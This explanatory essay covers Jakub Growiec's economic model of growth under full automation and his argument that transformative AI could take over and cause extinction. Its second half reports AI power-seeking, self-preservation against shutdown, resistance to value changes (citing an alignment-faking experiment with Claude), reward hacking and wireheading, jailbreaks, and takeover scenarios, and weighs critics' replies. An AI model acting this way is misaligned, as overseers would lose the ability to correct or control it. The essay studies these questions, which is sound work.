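# Jakub Growiec's economic analysis of existential risk from transformative AI

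## The 2024 paper and the growth model behind it

In *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), the Polish economist Jakub Growiec argues that artificial intelligence able to do all economically essential work would either speed up growth enormously or wipe out humanity. He expects such AI within one to four decades, when many people now living would still be alive, so he thinks the danger deserves high priority even from someone who cares nothing about future generations. Growiec is a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics and has spent most of his career studying the causes of long-run growth. The journal *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* received his manuscript in July 2023, accepted it in March 2024, published it online that July and included it in its last issue of the year. The paper's account of AI capabilities stops at GPT-4 and its rivals and is now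 out of date, but the economic argument does not depend on it.

*Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that outperforms people at every task essential to the economy and so could replace all human labour. Growiec uses the term interchangeably with superhuman general AI. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not TAI because it does only one thing. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Alignment* is agreement between an AI's goals and the long-run flourishing of humanity, and an AI without it is misaligned.

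The paper has no equations, which Growiec lists as a limitation because many of the questions it raises need quantitative answers. For his claim that TAI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, he cites his own earlier work, which readers would need to consult to judge the claim. The fullest statement of the theory is *Hardware and software*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024). Growiec also wrote a plain summary for the forum LessWrong, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, where he explains that studying growth led him to AI and that he then came to believe the coming growth would most likely not benefit humanity.

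### Hardware and software

The world's capacity to process, store and send data doubles every two or three years, while world output takes twenty or thirty years to double. Growiec's theory begins with this gap. He asks why the growth in data capacity has not yet sped up output growth, and under what conditions it would.

He and his co-authors begin with physics. Making anything takes a physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. They call whatever performs the action hardware, X, and whatever supplies the instructions software, S. Output Y depends on both:

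Y = F(X, S)

Hardware and software have broader meanings here than in everyday use. Hardware includes human muscle as well as machines, computers and robots. Software includes human thinking as well as digital programs, including AI. In *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec (2023) gives an example of machines replacing people in each category. An excavator replaces the muscle of a man with a shovel, which he calls mechanisation. A spreadsheet replaces a clerk's mental arithmetic, which he calls automation.

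Each input has a human part and a machine part:

X = ζN + K

S = A(hN + ψχK)

N is the number of workers, each of whom supplies an amount ζ of physical labour, measured in the same units as machines. K is the stock of physical capital. On the software side, h is the average worker's skill, χ is the share of capital that can run programs ("compute", such as computers and robots), and ψ measures the programs' quality. A is technological knowledge, a stock of useful instructions that both people and programs can use. Digital software grows in step with compute because copying a program costs almost nothing, so programs spread to all the machines that can run them.

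In the model, knowledge multiplies only software. Growiec and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that new ideas are information, and that a machine that moves a heavier load in the same time counts as more capital. If ideas could raise the output of hardware without limit, the model would produce explosive growth, but that would require unlimited gains in energy efficiency, which thermodynamics rules out.

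Hardware and software are complements, so output is zero if either input is zero. Cooking a meal, for example, requires both instructions (the recipe) and the means to carry them out (a cook and an oven). Because the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software (a measure of how easily one input can replace the other) is below 1, output per unit of hardware has an upper limit, however much software an economy accumulates. Within each input, people and machines are substitutes, which is why the equations use plus signs. Either a porter or a forklift can move a crate, and either a person or a chip can add up numbers.

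### Three economies in one equation

The model describes past economies when some of these terms are set to zero. Before about 1800 there were no engines or computers, so χ was zero and K stood for little more than land. Muscle and land were scarce, so output per worker could not rise above a fixed limit, even with endless new ideas, and income went to landowners and manual labourers.

Engines then let K grow. At first machines replaced muscle, and the owners of capital gained at the workers' expense, the trend that Marx described. But soon there was more hardware than the available workers could direct. Human thinking became the scarce input, and wages and the rewards of schooling rose for more than a century. With muscle negligible and χ still zero, the equation reduces to Y = F(K, AhN), the textbook model of an industrial economy, in which growth keeps pace with A. Growiec and colleagues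 warn that the Industrial Revolution is no guide to what happens when machines replace human thinking as well, because the new jobs it created for people whose muscle it had replaced were jobs that required thinking.

In the model, the digital economy begins in about 1980, when χ rises above zero. Programs start to replace human thinking, and income shifts towards the owners of software and later, if the process goes far enough, to the owners of computers. Growiec's 2022 book, *Accelerating Economic Growth*, applies the same scheme to 200,000 years of history and divides the major breakthroughs into energy (farming, the steam engine) and information (cumulative culture, the computer). In this scheme, AI is a powerful second wave of the digital era, as electricity was of the industrial era.

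### Partial and full automation

The plus sign inside S reflects the large assumption that a program can take over any thinking a person does. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec 2021; in print 2022) works out what follows when this assumption fails. It considers a task made of two sub-tasks, each useless without the other. Drafting a contract and approving it would be an example.

Suppose machines can draft but not approve. As they improve, they crowd people out of drafting, and everyone moves to approving, where human work is now the bottleneck. Pay rises, labour's share of income climbs towards 100%, and output nears a limit that adding machines cannot raise. If machines can also approve, little changes at first. People still have the advantage in approving, so their share of income keeps rising. Once machines are productive enough, they start approving too, and labour's share falls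 towards zero. An economy heading for full automation can therefore go through a period of strong demand for human work, and nobody can tell from good wages during that period which of the two paths it is on.

Growiec's real-world examples are less rigorous than his mathematics. He contrasts Kodak, which employed about 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of fifteen founded. He also presents Amazon as having removed human input from bookselling, although it employs more than a million people, many of them in warehouses. These examples show software displacing older businesses, but none is a case of full automation, and no such case exists yet to test the theory.

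In the full model the result takes three steps. Let K grow until workers are negligible beside machines. Hardware is then roughly K, and software roughly AψχK. Because doubling both the workers and the machines doubles output, K can come out of the bracket:

Y ≈ K · F(1, Aψχ)

As knowledge grows, the second factor approaches its ceiling, a, and output becomes a times K, which includes no human input. Under partial automation, S stays tied to AhN, so in the long run output can grow no faster than people's thinking, improved by new ideas.

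An example with invented numbers illustrates the switch. One unit of human thinking works with K units of machines, which also run K units of programs, and knowledge is held fixed. Hardware and software combine as twice their product divided by their sum, a simple formula for complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Thinking and programs combine by the same formula under partial automation but are added together under full automation.

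| Machines (K) | Output, partial automation | Labour's share | Output, full automation | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 25% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 77% | 10.5 | 4% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 97% | 100.5 | 0.5% |

With partial automation, output never passes 4, and people end up with nearly all of it. With full automation, output grows as fast as the stock of machines. If an economy with ten units of machines automated its last human task, its output would more than triple, from 3.1 to 10.5, while the wage would fall from about 2.4 to 0.45. The wage would then rise slowly to 0.5 and stay there. Growiec obtains the same flat wage when people and machines are perfect substitutes. If they are slightly less than perfect substitutes, wages rise, though more slowly than output. Even when their importance is zero, people can go on working for whatever they can earn in competition with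 machines, and unemployment appears only if they would rather not work for that wage.

### How fast is fast?

Growiec and colleagues expect growth to accelerate by an order of magnitude, from the 2–3% a year usual for world output to the 20–30% a year at which, on their reading, computing power has grown. They are cautious in one respect, since the same paper quotes 58% a year for general-purpose computing capacity since the 1980s. But neither figure comes out of the model. In *Industry 4.0?* the long-run growth rate under full automation is, in simplified form,

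g = s·a − δ

where s is the share of output that society invests and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Take s as 25% and δ as 5%. Growth of 25% then requires each unit of capital to yield 1.2 units of output a year. In rich countries it now yields roughly a third of a unit, which by the same formula gives growth of a little over 3%.

The possible growth rate therefore depends on how far a lies above today's level, which is very sensitive to the elasticity between hardware and software. With the values Growiec and colleagues choose for the United States (an elasticity of 0.83 and a weight of 0.44 on hardware), output per unit of hardware could rise about sixtyfold before reaching the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.6, the usual estimate for capital and labour, it could rise about 3.4-fold. The higher elasticity would permit growth far above 30% a year, and the lower one between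 10 and 25%.

The rapid past growth of computing power is also hard to extrapolate because it came largely from falling prices. Growiec and colleagues cite a fall of 53% a year in the cost of a standard calculation between 1940 and 2014. The growth formula has no term for falling prices because it assumes that a unit of output always buys one unit of capital. The model gives good reason to think that full automation would raise growth and tie it to the building of machines. The tenfold figure depends on a separate assumption that computing power will keep growing as it has.

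### The American record, 1968–2019

Growiec and colleagues also tried to measure their four inputs in the United States. To split labour into muscle and thinking, they took scores for how manual nearly 1,000 occupations are from O*NET, a database of what jobs involve, and combined them with survey data on hours worked. To split capital, they used official investment figures. They counted buildings entirely as hardware, intellectual property entirely as software, and 25 kinds of equipment as part hardware and part software, depending on how manual the users' jobs were.

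Digital software grew fastest, at 4.8% a year. Human thinking and physical capital each grew by 2.8%, and physical labour by 0.8%. GDP grew by an average of 2.7% a year. Human thinking accounted for 42% of that growth, digital software for 28%, physical capital for 24% and physical labour for 6%. Software as a whole grew about twice as fast as hardware (3.5% against 1.8%), as one would expect from the theory in an economy where programs are taking over some of the thinking.

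These figures are less solid than they look. The team chose the elasticities, rather than estimating them, so that the model would roughly reproduce average growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between mental and manual work. It also assumed that knowledge grew by 1.5% a year, so the tiny unexplained remainder is weak evidence for the model. If the tasks within each job are allowed to change over time, as West German data suggest they did, digital software explains 47% of growth and overtakes human thinking, at 42%.

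The calibrated elasticity of substitution between thinking and programs matters more for the argument about TAI. At 0.36, it makes them strong complements, which describes partial automation. The data come from before any switch to full automation, so they cannot show whether that switch will happen.

### Four futures

The model's possible futures depend on two assumptions, and the more important is whether machines can ever do every essential task. If they cannot, the outcome depends on whether past discoveries make new ones harder to find. If so, growth slows year by year, which economists call secular stagnation. Otherwise, the economy continues on balanced growth at about today's pace, because research and the equipment that researchers use keep contributing to each other's growth.

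If machines can do everything essential, the model leads to accelerated growth, in which computers are the scarce input and their owners earn the most. The fourth future, technological singularity, also assumes a new kind of programmable hardware that relieves the shortage of computers and accelerates growth a second time. Growiec and colleagues mention quantum computing as one candidate.

They treat accelerated growth as their baseline for reasons that lie outside the model. They cite philosophical and historical arguments that machines can match the human mind, and surveys in which AI experts expect them to do so. Because TAI by definition does every essential task, assuming that it arrives already means assuming full automation. Growiec (2026) keeps this baseline in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of seminar slides that also covers newer work with Klaus Prettner on whether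 humanity would be better off without TAI.

### Would something else hold growth back?

One objection to the model is that removing one bottleneck exposes the next, and the model is most vulnerable to this on energy. The equation treats energy, raw materials and data as free, or at least too plentiful ever to run short. Growiec and colleagues give sunlight as their example and leave the matter to later research. Yet Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, lists reliable energy among the things that advanced AI will need, along with robots, sensors and bandwidth. A lasting shortage of any of them would lower the growth rate by an amount that the model cannot be used to estimate.

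A shortage of chips undermines the theory less, because the model predicts that compute will be scarce. After full automation, output grows only as fast as people or machines can build computers, so if building them takes longer than in the past, growth is slower too. Growiec and colleagues accept that physical limits have already slowed the shrinking of chips and may constrain computing well before it reaches the theoretical minimum of energy per calculation. They reply that the scarcer compute becomes, the greater the reward for finding a way around the shortage.

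The objection that some tasks will resist automation is more fundamental. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, two economists whose work on automation Growiec contrasts with his own, have argued that new tasks keep appearing in which people have the advantage, and that these restore the demand for labour. Growiec answers that this holds only while machines cannot do new tasks when they first appear, whereas TAI would do them from the start. But he accepts in *Industry 4.0?* that acceleration would be impossible if essential tasks remained unautomated. He disagrees with the sceptics about what machines will be able to do, a question economics can do little to answer.

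Growiec's formulas describe the end state, when machines vastly outnumber people, but do not show when it would arrive. For the speed of the change, his 2024 paper relies on the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated in 2023 that AI would need only three to five years to go from being able to automate 20% of mental tasks to being able to automate all of them. By contrast, *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models an economy in which each task yields data that help to automate others. They derive the conditions under which automation stays partial or becomes complete, and find that even complete automation is always slow in the long run. If the last tasks are slow to automate, an economy could stay close to the ceiling in the table above for a long while, with high wages and modest growth, even though machines could eventually do every task.

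People may choose to keep some of those last tasks for themselves. Growiec and colleagues count management and strategic decisions among the essential tasks, so as long as people reserved those decisions for themselves, the economy would remain only partly automated and growth would not undergo the acceleration.

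## How faster growth could lead to loss of control and extinction

Growiec does not expect people to stay in control of decisions for long. In his account, companies race to build transformative AI, competition pushes firms and governments to let it decide for them, and the AI then gathers power to pursue goals that its developers failed to align with human flourishing. Each step depends on assumptions that are not in the growth model.

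### The race to build TAI

Software is cheap to copy, so the firm with the best product can serve the whole market, and digital industries tend to be dominated by a few very large firms. Growiec extends this pattern to TAI. Because TAI could do any job, the firm that won the race to build it would capture most of the economy, and without new policies the profits would go to its shareholders. Whoever deployed TAI first would also set its goals, and so impose their own preferences on humanity's future. Growiec concludes that laboratories may keep racing even when they know the result will probably be bad for people.

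If a rival will build a dangerous AI anyway, a company that stops gives up the potential gains without removing the danger. But a company that expects its AI to escape control cannot also expect to choose the AI's goals or enjoy the profits. The race therefore depends on optimism as much as on fear, since someone must believe that their own AI is more likely to turn out well than a rival's. Growiec explains this optimism by what Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories judge the danger separately and any of them can go ahead, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even when the average judgement is correct. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the likely decision-makers, political leaders and the heads of AI companies, seem, from their careers, unusually tolerant of this kind of risk.

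Growiec also sees no obvious point at which a careful company would stop. Developers have found abilities in large models that nobody predicted before training, so a team working on something narrower, such as language or driving, could build TAI without expecting to. And an AI somewhat below human level could improve itself quickly by using much of the world's computing power that is now idle or doing other work.

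### Handing over decisions

The 2024 paper treats strategic decisions as just another kind of task that TAI could do, but they are central to Growiec and Prettner's argument. They argue that human decisions would hold back growth, so a growth explosion requires AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the decisive choices and people can no longer intervene.

They expect competition to bring this about. In a forum comment, Growiec imagines a firm that has automated every job except the chief executive's. The human chief executive slows the firm down, perhaps by orders of magnitude, until a fully automated competitor drives it out of the market. Armies may face even stronger pressure. In the March 2025 essay *The apocalypse is near*, Growiec writes that if AI had to ask permission before every significant action, the world would develop only at the pace of human thought.

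Growiec uses the same reasoning to explain an oddity in surveys of AI researchers, who expect machines to become able to do every task long before they expect the full automation of labour. Some lag is natural, because robots may be expensive at first and laws may delay automation. But he suspects that some respondents give a much later date for full automation because they resist admitting that AI might take over.

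The argument gives a good reason why people would hand decisions over to AI, but a much weaker one why they could not take them back. Shareholders can hold a right to dismiss the chief executive, and seldom use it, without slowing the company down. People might likewise let AI act at machine speed while keeping the power to replace it. Growiec and Prettner expect takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities grow so much faster than human ones. This is a serious point, since a right of dismissal is of little use to owners who cannot follow what the manager is doing, or whose firm would collapse without him. But competition by itself would only put people who take decisions back at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage would be smaller if every competitor had to do the same. Takeover would be permanent only if the AI resisted or people had forgotten how to manage without it.

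The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect economic transformation to take decades, because inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. They also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Growiec complains that most economists assume, without saying so, that people will stay in control. He agrees that AI was still a tool in January 2026, but thinks it will stop being one.

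The two sides may disagree less about delegating decisions to AI than it seems. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to defer to AI on most or all big decisions. If so, the disagreement is mainly about whether the executives could still overrule the AI.

Another critic questions whether handing control to AI is bad. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an aligned AI might decide better than selfish and closed-minded humans, and refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. Growiec and Prettner largely agree, as their best scenario is a takeover by an aligned AI. Growiec is gloomier in his own January 2026 essay, *On visions of a “good future” for humanity*, where he says he can imagine no concrete path to such an outcome. He also has an intuition, which he admits he cannot prove, that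 people would never accept an effective loss of control, so even a bloodless and well-meant takeover could turn out dystopian.

Growiec expects a single AI to end up in charge, because the first superhuman model could copy itself onto other machines almost at once and entrench its lead. He acknowledges that he may be wrong, and that other researchers worry more about several competing AIs or about a slow decline without violence.

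### Why an AI might seek power

An AI could resist its owners without malice or consciousness. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes this point in his thesis of instrumental convergence, which says that almost any final goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and its goals, acquire resources, use them efficiently and improve its technology. Growiec combines this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a more intelligent AI is not necessarily kinder.

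Growiec calls the pursuit of these four aims local control maximization. It is local because each agent knows and influences only a small part of the world. The agents' efforts collide, and the overall result may be one that none of them chose. In *On visions of a “good future” for humanity* he presents this as an empirical description of how people and other living things behave. He writes in a forum comment that an AI might have a further goal, such as making paperclips, but need not, just as humanity probably has no purpose beyond survival, multiplication and what serves them. He considers pursuit of the four aims the one default outcome, and rejects the hope that sufficiently intelligent minds will discover an objective morality and obey it.

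Growiec's main support is an analogy with human history. Natural selection produced humans by favouring whatever helped genes to spread. About 70,000 years ago, people began to accumulate knowledge across generations. They could then change their surroundings far faster than selection could change humans, and they turned to aims of their own. "We are ourselves a first instance of advanced intelligence with misaligned goals," Growiec writes. Companies now select AI programs for usefulness and profit, and he expects a sufficiently powerful program to escape their control in the same way, by working on a much shorter time scale.

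The analogy with evolution shows that a process can produce an intelligence whose aims differ from what the process selected for. It is weaker as a forecast, because natural selection had no foresight and could not examine or correct its products. Growiec grants that people, unlike evolution, do research on alignment.

Philosophers have questioned whether an AI would pursue power just because power is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) does not dispute that power helps with many goals. But he points out that money does too, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI would bring about a catastrophe only if it cared so little about such things that it was willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals. Ordinary misalignment is much less severe. For example,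 an AI that valued drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless.

Growiec would probably answer that bank customers are the wrong comparison because individuals live among rough equals, with courts and markets to settle their conflicts. Humanity as a whole has put itself above all other species and keeps animals mostly because they are useful, and he expects a far more capable AI to treat people the same way. This reply works against Thorstad's example only if the AI has no scruples. Whether it has any is a question about alignment that instrumental convergence cannot settle.

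Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He models an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, gives it random goals, and shows that it will tend to favour having more power under several definitions of power. But he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goal. For example, whether a shipping fleet gives an AI more power than a laboratory depends on what the AI is trying to do. He concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about behaviour in general, but more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Growiec and Prettner cite Tarsney in support of their argument, and his results do support it for the superhuman AI they have in mind, but less so for the weaker systems that will come first. He also thinks it unclear whether reliable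 alignment will be hard.

### Why more computing power may not bring alignment

Growiec argues that developers cannot fix alignment by training a larger model on more data, as they often can when an AI lacks some ability. Training rewards a measurable proxy for what people want, and a more powerful AI is better at finding where the two differ. One program that played Atari games learned to pause the game forever to avoid the penalty for losing.

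Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right thing to reward. Even if that choice is perfect, the trained AI may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards, which is the problem of inner alignment. It may also learn to tamper with the reward, which researchers call wireheading.

Against this, Thorstad points out that many well-known examples of such failures involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. His test shows that the model could give the right answer, but it does not show how a more capable AI would act with real power. In his forum comments, Growiec accepts that AI will probably learn human values,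 but this does little to reassure him because those values include a taste for power. People need an AI that cares for them selflessly and for ever, which he considers a "fragile, tiny target".

AI companies hope to use computing power to help solve alignment. They plan to build AI researchers that help align slightly more capable successors, which do the same for the next generation. OpenAI announced a version of this plan in 2023 and has since abandoned it. Growiec objected that nobody had explained how to make sure the automated researcher was not itself a misaligned TAI. This objection is strong if the researcher has to be as capable as a TAI, but computing power would help with alignment if a weaker researcher could do useful work that people could check.

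Growiec also insists that the first attempt to set an AI's goals must succeed, because people can't correct mistakes in those goals once the AI can outwit anyone who tries to reprogram it. He doubts that anyone could write down in advance what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, since moral views have changed so much over the centuries. He therefore considers it very important to make TAI corrigible, so that people can correct its goals later. This is difficult because an AI has a reason to protect whatever goals it already has. Growiec and Prettner cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values.

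This argument assumes a sharp threshold, and that developers can learn too little from weaker systems about the one that crosses it. If AI gained ability and influence gradually, developers could learn from many failures that did limited harm. Growiec replies in *On visions of a “good future” for humanity* that nobody knows where the thresholds are. He names three: superhuman ability to carry out plans, AI that replaces human thinking instead of complementing it, and AI that improves itself. He thinks crossing any one of them would end human control, and that people would find out only afterwards.

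### Evidence from models' behaviour

The 2024 paper has little direct evidence of AI seeking power. OpenAI's early tests suggested that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Growiec relies more on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, for instance by presenting the question as fiction. He infers that safety training had only masked the model's misalignment. But jailbreaks are little evidence that a model has aims of its own, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user asks against its developer's wishes. They do show that its restrictions are weak.

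Later evidence bears more directly on Growiec's argument. His 2026 essay cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. The experiment with Claude is also relevant, because Growiec expects an AI's goals to become fixed through its resistance to a change of values.

Neither result shows a model gathering power, and a model can have coherent preferences without having a preference for power. Thorstad adds that no known case of an AI pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation comes close to what a catastrophe would require. But good behaviour in tests cannot show what a model would do if nobody could correct it.

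### From two probabilities to four

The 2024 paper splits the risk into the probability that TAI arrives and the probability that its goals are misaligned. Growiec thinks TAI's arrival may be nearly certain if policy does not change. He calls misalignment the default, and puts the chance of disaster from a misaligned, power-seeking TAI at close to 100%. He gives no overall figure, but quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that TAI contributes about ten percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his view that misalignment is the default. If TAI is almost certain to come this century and almost always fatal when misaligned, a 10% risk means that alignment succeeds about nine times in ten.

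His timeline of one to four decades, or roughly 2034 to 2064, has held up better. He based it on forecasts that had become sharply earlier after GPT-4. The median expert prediction fell from about 2060 to 2047, and the central forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 2041 to 2032. The Metaculus forecast was still 2032 in April 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and shows that all those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

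The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives more cautious forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of past predictions, said 2047. Both dates fall within Growiec's range, but TAI would also have to master physical work, so it might come later.

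Growiec and Prettner replace the two probabilities with four. TAI arrives within a chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p2. If it takes over, it is misaligned from the start with probability p3. If it is aligned at first, it is non-corrigible with probability p4, and goes wrong later when circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

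p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

Set all four to 0.5. Misalignment from the start contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and later failure contributes half as much again, 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Other values can give a similar total and a very different future:

| p1, p2, p3, p4 | No TAI | TAI without takeover | Takeover, good outcome | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
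| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match overall public estimates by well-known figures in AI. They call the values illustrations and ask readers not to attribute them to those people, because nobody has yet asked experts for the four probabilities separately. The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so a world without takeover counts as free of AI risk.

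### Five ways to fail

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways a takeover could end badly. In the simplest, an AI does not value human consumption and puts every resource into something else, such as paperclips, so people die immediately.

An AI might also pursue too narrow a version of human welfare. Suppose that people need two kinds of goods and the AI values only one. The AI then cuts the other to zero, even if it is fresh water or oxygen, because providing it uses resources without adding anything the AI values. Too wide a version is just as dangerous, because the AI then also produces something that it counts as good for people but that kills them, such as a new addictive drug. In both cases, the disaster may not happen until the necessary technology exists.

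The fourth danger is that side effects of growth, such as pollution or a loss of purpose, build up unnoticed. A corrigible AI would divert resources to safety once the danger became clear, whereas one with fixed goals would carry on. Finally, the AI might stop working and leave people dependent on machines they cannot run. Growiec and Prettner accept that humanity might survive this.

Apart from that case, misalignment in their scheme always ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment, which excludes Thorstad's green-tea example. If only half of all misaligned or non-corrigible takeovers were catastrophic, the 19% would fall to about 9%. Defining an AI as misaligned only when its goals would lead to disaster would avoid the problem, but p3 would then have to be lower, and evidence of minor faults in today's models would be less useful for estimating it.

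## Objections the paper answers and its case for slowing AI

Growiec answers four objections to spending large sums on AI safety. Most are criticisms of longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future deserves priority, and of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that longtermism came from. Effective altruist donors pay for much of the research on existential risk. Growiec's defence rests mainly on the premise that the danger is only one to four decades away, and it does not require accepting longtermism.

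### People alive now and the poorest among them

Critics complain that longtermists divert money from global health and extreme poverty to a few institutes in rich countries, for benefits nobody can measure. They also see a conflict of interest, because many researchers who warn of the danger depend on donors who already believe in it. Growiec replies that the two sides want to maximise different things. Longtermists add up wellbeing over all future generations, whereas the critics seem to count only people alive today, with a penalty for inequality. He sees no prospect of settling that dispute, but thinks an imminent risk removes the need to settle it, since a catastrophe in 2045 would kill many of the people the critics want to help. On the conflict of interest, he asks why governments and companies leave this research to philanthropists.

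Some critics add that AI safety gives wealthy donors an excuse not to share their money with the world's poor. Growiec accepts that transfers to the poor do good and that global inequality is probably high enough to harm productivity. But because extinction would kill rich and poor alike, he argues that even someone who cares strongly about inequality should rank preventing it above redistribution, provided that the risk is "sufficiently imminent and large".

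People do not all have an equal interest in preventing extinction, even though it would kill everyone. A child who will die of malaria next year without a bed net gains nothing from safer AI in 2045. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a forum guide for researchers, names inequality aversion and the discount rate as two classic disputes that affect which problems people put first. Someone who judges a society by its worst-off members could reasonably put the child first. Growiec also suggests taking the money for AI safety from armies or luxury consumption, but that money could buy bed nets too, so people would still have to choose between the two.

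Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that health spending saves one life per $5,000, or 200,000 lives per billion dollars. With 8 billion people alive, a billion dollars spent on AI safety research would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000 (0.0025 percentage points), even without counting future generations. That reduction seems small, but the fact that the danger is imminent is not evidence that the spending would achieve it.

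### Pascal's mugging

The third objection, Pascal's mugging, is named after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the victim's wallet. Critics say that longtermists ask for money in the same way. Growiec cites an estimate that 6.25 × 10¹⁷ people could live in the future. If so, a donation that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁷ saves about six lives in expectation, so almost any request looks justified.

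Growiec replies that the probability of extinction is far from minute. Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity will not survive this century at one in six, scholars at a 2008 Oxford conference put it at 19%, and the astronomer Martin Rees puts it at 50%. These are only opinions, and even accurate estimates of the risk would not answer the objection, which is about the chance that trying to prevent extinction would make a difference. In Pascal's mugging, the tiny probability is the chance that handing over the wallet makes a difference. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the risk would be enormous, but donations would do nothing to reduce it.

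Growiec says that alignment research could significantly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate how much a given sum would reduce it. The claim is less convincing because he also describes alignment as very hard, with only one chance to get it right. He sees some truth in an April Fools' Day post in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky advised humanity to give up on survival and die with more dignity.

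His best evidence that money would help is indirect. He cites Benjamin Hilton of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who reported that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, against billions on making AI more capable, and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* explains that such figures matter because researchers in a neglected field may not yet have made the easiest discoveries. But Hilton's figures describe the field before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They were already old when Growiec's paper came out, and they don't show how neglected the field is in 2026. Even a large gap between the two budgets doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve.

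### Discounting the future

Economists usually give future wellbeing less weight than present wellbeing, and longtermists object to this. Growiec traces the habit to impatience, uncertainty and the chance of dying before the future arrives. He concedes that discounting is a good argument against spending much on risks in the far future, but it does far less to a risk that is close. At a discount rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously, a loss t years away keeps a share e^(−0.03t) of its weight:

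| Years until the loss | Weight it keeps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 47% |
| 40 | 30% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | about one ten-trillionth |

If population and wellbeing stayed constant, extinction in 25 years would destroy 47% of all discounted wellbeing from today onwards. The true share may be higher, because ordinary discount rates already include some allowance for the risk of death, so anyone who adds extinction risk separately should use a lower rate to avoid double counting.

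This reply is the most convincing of the four, and it also helps with Pascal's mugging. Discounting removes nearly all of the 10¹⁷ future people from the calculation, so the case no longer depends on a vast reward. But if TAI were a century away, almost nobody alive today would live to see it, the poor would have a stronger claim on the money, and the loss would be discounted to a twentieth of its value.

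### Do investors expect transformative AI?

One objection is that investors would be worried if the danger were so close. Growiec sees no sign that they are, but he thinks markets are failing to price the risk because investors rely on past data, and there is none for extinction. He compares AI with mortgage lending, which was profitable for years before the 2007–09 financial crisis while an unpriced risk built up. He allows that AI may already be making investors more uncertain in ways that are hard to trace. A simpler reason for investors to ignore extinction is that nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

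Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that one price should reveal such fears anyway. This is the long-term real interest rate, the rate left after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When savings are scarce, borrowers have to pay more for them. The simplest version of this theory, with a term for extinction added, is

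r = ρ + θg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ the discount rate, g the expected growth of consumption, θ a measure of how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, and m the yearly probability of extinction. Take ρ as 1%, θ as 1 and growth as 2%, and the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 8%.

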